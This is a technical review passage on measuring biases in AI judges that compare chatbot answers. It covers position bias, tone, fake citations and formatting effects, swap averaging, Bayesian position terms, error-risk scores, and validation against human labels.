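Tone had a larger effect in the tests of Lukassen and colleagues. Each of their 150 questions had two correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote one of the two in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Rewriting the better answer lowered the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%. The order of the answers stayed the same, so position can't explain the fall. The language models from 2026 also reacted to tone, at least as much as the two older ones, although order hardly affected them anymore.

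Some of this reaction may be justified, because the better answer in each pair was the clearer one, and an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear. Some rewrites changed almost every language model's verdict, and others changed almost none. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only human judgments of the rewritten answers could show whether the models were biased against the tone or responding correctly to lost clarity.

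Fake citations had a similar effect, which a different kind of averaging would hide. The median typed decision model was right on 66% of pairs without citations, 81% with a fake citation on the worse answer, and 41% with one on the better answer, because these models were less likely to choose a cited answer. A benchmark that put the citation on each answer equally often would show about 61% accuracy, only 5 points below the original. Lukassen and colleagues therefore advise placing each cue where it can do harm, or on both answers, and they report the two cases separately.

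Averaging over orders removes a cue tied to a position but not one tied to an answer. In another of their tests, the prompt claims that 90% of people prefer Assistant B, and five of the eight typed decision models followed such claims. If a developer's prompt contains a sentence like this and it stays the same when the answers swap, it supports a different answer in each order, so its effect cancels like a preference for a position. If the software updates the sentence so that it keeps supporting the same answer, its effect stays in the average.

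Adding judges is not a reliable remedy either, because judges that err on the same prompts will often form a majority for the wrong answer. When Lukassen and colleagues modeled which prompts cause flips, the effects of individual prompts on typed decision models had a correlation of 0.95 with their effects on 2026 language models.

### Storing both verdicts

If software saves both verdicts for each pair, a developer can also check whether the averaged preference follows quality. Gondara and colleagues had three judges each compare 500 candidate answers with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt, in both orders. They calculated $q$ and $b$ from each pair of verdicts, on their scale from −2 to +2, and compared $q$ with the quality gap between the answers, as measured by GPT-4's scores.

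| Judge | Mean $q$ | Mean $b$ | Correlation of $q$ with the quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.52 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.16 | −0.33 | 0.37 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −0.07 | +0.89 | 0.10 |

The reference answers were slightly better than the average candidate, so a good judge should have a negative mean $q$. But the mean does not measure skill, and the correlation is more informative. Nemotron's verdicts depended mostly on position, and what remained after removing $b$ hardly correlated with quality. An averaged judge built on Nemotron would pass every swap test but be of little use.

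With 500 pairs, the 95% interval for $b$ extended about 0.1 on either side of the estimate, which was narrow enough to show that two of the judges favored place B and the third favored place A. But many flips can occur even when the mean $b$ is zero, so a report needs the flip rate as well.

The spread of $b$ over pairs can also help find an error that averaging leaves in place. In the earlier example with margins of 3 and 4, where the averaged judge picks the wrong answer, $b$ is 3.5. If $b$ is close to 2 on nearly all of the judge's other pairs, this pair stands out and is worth checking. An unusual $b$ doesn't prove that the average is wrong, because $b$ may vary between questions for harmless reasons.

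An analyst can detect surface preferences in stored values of $q$ by including differences in length and formatting in a regression. Gondara and colleagues made a similar adjustment after training small models on answers that a judge had selected. Four other judges compared the models' replies to 300 prompts with strong reference answers, in both orders, and these models did better than models trained on randomly chosen answers. Adjusting for length and markdown changed the differences by less than 0.02, so the models had not won by writing longer or more formatted replies. Unlike a swap test, such a regression works on averaged verdicts, but it can't show whether a longer reply won because of its length or because it contained more useful material.

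### Estimating a position term for each judge

The position term that corrects for lost sensitivity also helps when most pairs appear in only one order. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, with each comparison shown in both orders. The comparisons came from three public datasets covering 20, 6 and 5 chatbots. They then tested their method on the five judges that react most to order, with the answers swapped in only 5% of the comparisons. A fit that pooled the verdicts and ignored order predicted held-out human votes much worse than it had with both orders, and adding eight artificial judges that always followed position made it worse still. The fits with a position term for each judge stayed stable throughout.

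Such a model's strength estimates exclude a constant position effect, but they still include the judge's bias toward markdown or longer answers. Cai and colleagues treat the judge's disagreement with people as a separate problem that needs human data.

*BayesJudge* extends the approach to judges that may call ties. It estimates a preference $\theta$ for answer 1 and a tie parameter for each pair, and a position preference $\beta$ for each judge. As in the additive model, the log-odds of a verdict for answer 1 over answer 2 are $2\theta + 2\beta$ in one order and $2\theta - 2\beta$ in the other. The tie parameter cancels from both, so ambiguity in the pair does not distort the estimate of $\beta$. With only one order, $\theta$ and $\beta$ could explain a high score for answer 1 equally well.

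In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, the method estimated $\beta$ at 0.01 for a judge with no position preference and at 1.40 for a judge built to favor the first position. With only one order per pair, the estimate stayed wrong. Fixing $\beta$ at zero lowered the model's average probability for unseen verdicts by a factor of about 1.7. That simulation had a strong position bias built in, so estimating $\beta$ may help less with real judges.

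*BayesJudge* also shows why letting evaluators call a tie helps diagnose errors. If an evaluator must choose and picks answer 1 in 60% of cases, the true shares could be 60% for answer 1 and 40% for answer 2, or 30% and 20% with 50% ties. No amount of forced-choice data can distinguish these two possibilities. The model accounts for position bias but no other bias of AI judges, so a preference for longer answers would end up in $\theta$.

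### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

Stored verdicts also help find individual errors. On flipped pairs, the averaged verdict can be much better than a coin toss or hardly better, as the earlier estimates for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o showed. A developer can measure its accuracy on a small labeled sample of flipped pairs and, if the accuracy is low, send such pairs to a person.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use the reaction to swaps as one of three warning signs for a panel of judges. They need no correct answers to calculate the risk that the panel's majority verdict is wrong. Each judge reports the probability $p$ that a given answer wins, first under the original conditions and then under changed ones, such as the opposite order or a stricter rubric. The model for judge $j$, item $i$ and condition $c$ is

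$$\ln\frac{p_{ijc}}{1 - p_{ijc}} = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the panel's shared preference, $a_j$ is how strongly judge $j$ responds to it, and $b_j$ is the judge's own lean. $\delta_c$ is the typical shift that the changed condition causes across judges, and $\kappa_{jc}$ is the additional shift in judge $j$. The probability always refers to the same answer, so a preference for whichever answer comes first appears as a shift between the two orders.

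The model yields three signals for each item:

1. uncertainty, which is high when the panel's average probability is close to one half;
2. mismatch, which is high when a judge's probability differs from what the other judges' verdicts predict, or when the judge is itself unsure;
3. sensitivity, which is high when the changed conditions would move the probabilities a lot.

Ba and colleagues convert each signal into a percentile $z$ among unlabeled reference items and combine the three:

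$$\text{risk} = 1 - \left[(1 - z_1)(1 - z_2)(1 - z_3)\right]^{1/3}.$$

On one item from Chatbot Arena, all the judges picked the same answer under the original conditions, but people preferred the other one. Uncertainty and mismatch were unremarkable, at 0.65 and 0.48, but sensitivity was at the top of its range, which brought the risk to 0.97. Without the sensitivity signal, the same formula gives 0.58, so this error would have looked like an ordinary verdict.

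The table compares the risk score with the best of four simpler measures of uncertainty on each benchmark. Each figure is the probability that a wrong verdict is rated riskier than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Benchmark | Sensitivity signal | Best simpler measure | Risk score | Panel's errors, all items | Panel's errors, safest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | yes | 0.674 | 0.696 | 34.3% | 19.5% |
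| LLMBar | yes | 0.640 | 0.654 | 37.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | yes | 0.603 | 0.632 | 21.0% | 16.0% |
| HaluEval | no | 0.728 | 0.732 | 19.4% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | no | 0.787 | 0.794 | 23.0% | 6.2% |

The improvement over the best simpler measure is 0.014 to 0.029 where the score includes reactions to changed conditions, and 0.004 to 0.007 where it does not. This would be expected if the reactions carry information about errors, but it is weak evidence because the benchmarks differ in many other ways, and LLMBar and LLMEval² had only 83 and 40 test items. The sensitivity signal applies each judge's typical shifts to the item's estimated preference, so an item's own flips matter only through that estimate. Whether a simple record of flips would predict errors just as well remains open.

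The method needs probabilities from several judges and many calls, such as 30 per item on LLMBar, where five judges answered under six conditions. If the software stored only the average of the two orders, nobody could estimate $\delta_c$ or $\kappa_{jc}$ for the swap. The method also misses errors that every judge makes confidently under every condition, such as a shared preference for markdown. Ba and colleagues warn that a low risk does not guarantee a correct verdict when judges share a bias.

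### Identical answers and known differences

Another test shows the judge the same answer twice. Any verdict other than a tie must then come from position or chance. The test is useless on an averaged judge, because its margin for two copies of answer $x$ is

$$M(x, x) = \frac{V(x, x) - V(x, x)}{2} = 0,$$

whatever the raw judge does. The tester has to give the identical answers to the raw judge.

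A good result on identical pairs is only weak evidence that a judge has no position bias. Gondara and colleagues ran 4,000 of these comparisons per judge. Nemotron called a tie on 42.3% of them, and its mean verdict was 0.92 in favor of place A, almost the same as its $b$ of 0.89 on different answers. DeepSeek and Qwen called ties on 95.8% and 99.6% of the identical pairs, but both favored place B by 0.33 on different answers. They probably call a tie because the texts match, without weighing them, so position affects their verdicts only when the answers differ.

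A judge that calls every pair a tie also passes this test perfectly. Detecting such a judge requires pairs with a known difference in quality, on which an averaged judge can fail. Soumik cut 25 comprehensive answers to about 40% of their length, which made them clearly less complete. The five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases.

A judge that always picks the longer answer gets all of these pairs right too. Only in combination with the padded answers, where greater length adds nothing, do the pairs separate the possible judges:

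| Judge | Identical answers | Padded and original | Complete and shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls a tie | tie | tie | tie (wrong) |
| Always picks the longer answer | tie | padded | complete (correct) |
| Follows quality | tie | tie or original | complete (correct) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the complete answer over the shortened one every time, but it also strongly preferred padded answers, so its perfect score overstates its judgment. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the complete answer in 96% of these pairs and did not favor padding, which is consistent with judging by quality.

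The difficulty of the test also depends on the size of the difference between the answers. An answer with more than half its text missing is easy to recognise. Brocai and Becker found a similar effect of size for swaps when they compared the closest and most distant school texts. A judge may detect large differences but miss the small ones that separate two good chatbots, so the tester should use several sizes of difference, including some as small as those the evaluation has to detect.

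### Edits that should change the verdict

Judges can also be tested with small edits whose effect on the correct verdict is known. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues did this with seven judges and found an invariance of 0.945 but a sensitivity of only 0.319.

Even the 31.9% may be an overestimate. The judges also changed 5.5% of their verdicts after edits that should not matter. If they changed about as many for no good reason after the other edits, only about 26% of verdicts changed because of what the edit did. Someone who measured only invariance would have seen a figure close to 95% and might have approved all seven judges.

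Measured sensitivity depends on the kind of edit. In one test by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo broke the reasoning in the better of two answers, which made the other answer better. The median typed decision model lowered the probability of the damaged answer by 0.83 on average, a strong and correct reaction. A changed scope, such as "in all basins" for "in this basin", is much harder to notice than a broken argument. A sensitivity figure is therefore of little use without examples of the edits.

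This test works unchanged on an averaged judge, because averaging does not determine how the judge responds to a new text. The tester runs the whole procedure before and after the edit, which takes four calls per pair with two orders. If the procedure declares ties, the tester must decide beforehand whether a move from a winner to a tie counts as a change. The averaged margin is more informative than the verdict here, since it can shift even when the edit is too small to change the winner.

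Making the edits takes the most work, because someone who knows the subject has to confirm that the edits meant to change the correct verdict do so and that the others don't. The test measures how the judge reacts to these particular errors, not how often real chatbots make them.

### Comparison with human labels

Agreement with human labels remains informative after averaging, because averaging does not guarantee it. But people also have surface preferences. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and AI judges. An AI judge that copied these preferences would agree with human labels more often, but for the wrong reason.

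Soumik also ran the markdown test on people. Two annotators compared the formatted and plain versions in 30 pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. With so few pairs, the human figure is compatible with no preference, but it is far below the figures for the most affected judges. For an evaluation meant to predict what users like, the human preference is a better target than zero preference.

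A judge can also agree more with people without becoming less biased. The longer prompt that raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on MT-Bench slightly raised its markdown preference too, from 0.68 to 0.73. Presumably the prompt made Claude better at judging content, but it still chose by formatting when the content was equal.

The same AI judge can also look well or badly aligned depending on which people supply the labels. *BayesJudge* used a dataset of summaries rated by three experts and five crowdworkers, with verdicts from GPT-4o-mini in both orders. The method tried to predict each person's labels from the other people's labels and the AI judge's verdicts. Adding the AI judge raised prediction accuracy from 43.7% to 65.3% for experts but lowered it from 68.9% to 42.3% for crowdworkers.

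Human labels are expensive, and Cai and colleagues calculate when a few of them are enough. To rank $N$ chatbots from human votes alone, an analyst has to estimate $N - 1$ numbers. If the analyst instead takes the shared ranking of many AI judges, corrected for position, and uses the votes only to set its scale, there is one number to estimate. With $n$ human votes, the expected errors, measured as excess prediction loss per vote, are approximately

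$$\frac{N - 1}{2n} \quad \text{for votes alone}, \qquad \frac{1}{2n} + \Delta \quad \text{for the scaled ranking},$$

where $\Delta$ is the loss that remains because people and AI judges value different things. For 20 chatbots, the scaled ranking is better as long as $\Delta$ is below $9/n$.

The first terms shrink as votes accumulate, but $\Delta$ does not. If all the judges favor a chatbot for its formatting and people do not, further judge calls won't reduce $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is 0.005, the AI judges' ranking still gives the smaller error at 800 votes, where the threshold is about 0.011. Beyond 1,800 votes, the human votes alone give the smaller error. Cai and colleagues also propose a method that chooses how much weight to give the AI judges according to how well the result predicts votes left out of the fit. It gave the human votes more weight when there were few AI verdicts.

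### What to report about an averaged judge

Gondara and colleagues ask evaluators to report four things about any AI judge: the exact format of the question, how often two answers get the same score, how they balanced the positions along with the estimated $b$, and the share of replies that the software could read. An averaged judge calls for some further details:

- the reorderings in the average and the rule for combining the verdicts, so that readers know which invariance tests the judge passes automatically;
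- the flip rate of the raw judge, next to the rate at which it changes its verdict on identical prompts;
- the decisiveness of the averaged judge;
- its preferences for length, formatting and tone on answers with equal content, with the sign of each;
- its sensitivity to edits that should change the verdict, with sample edits;
- its agreement with human labels, and who supplied them.

Decisiveness belongs on the list because it changes win rates. Suppose chatbot 1 wins 75% of the pairs on which a judge names a winner, and every tie counts as half a win. A judge that names a winner on 40% of pairs gives chatbot 1 a win rate of 60%, and one that names a winner on 80% gives it 70%. For this reason, Gondara and colleagues compared win rates only when they came from the same evaluation judge.

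The most useful addition is a record of both verdicts for each pair, with the position of each answer. It lets readers run these checks themselves and makes mistakes in the analysis easier to correct. Soumik's original analysis of length preferences confused an answer's position with its length, although the longer answer was in position A in only 34 of the 50 pairs. Matching each verdict to the chosen answer corrected the scores and showed that Claude Sonnet 4 was the only one of the five judges with more than a negligible preference for shorter answers.
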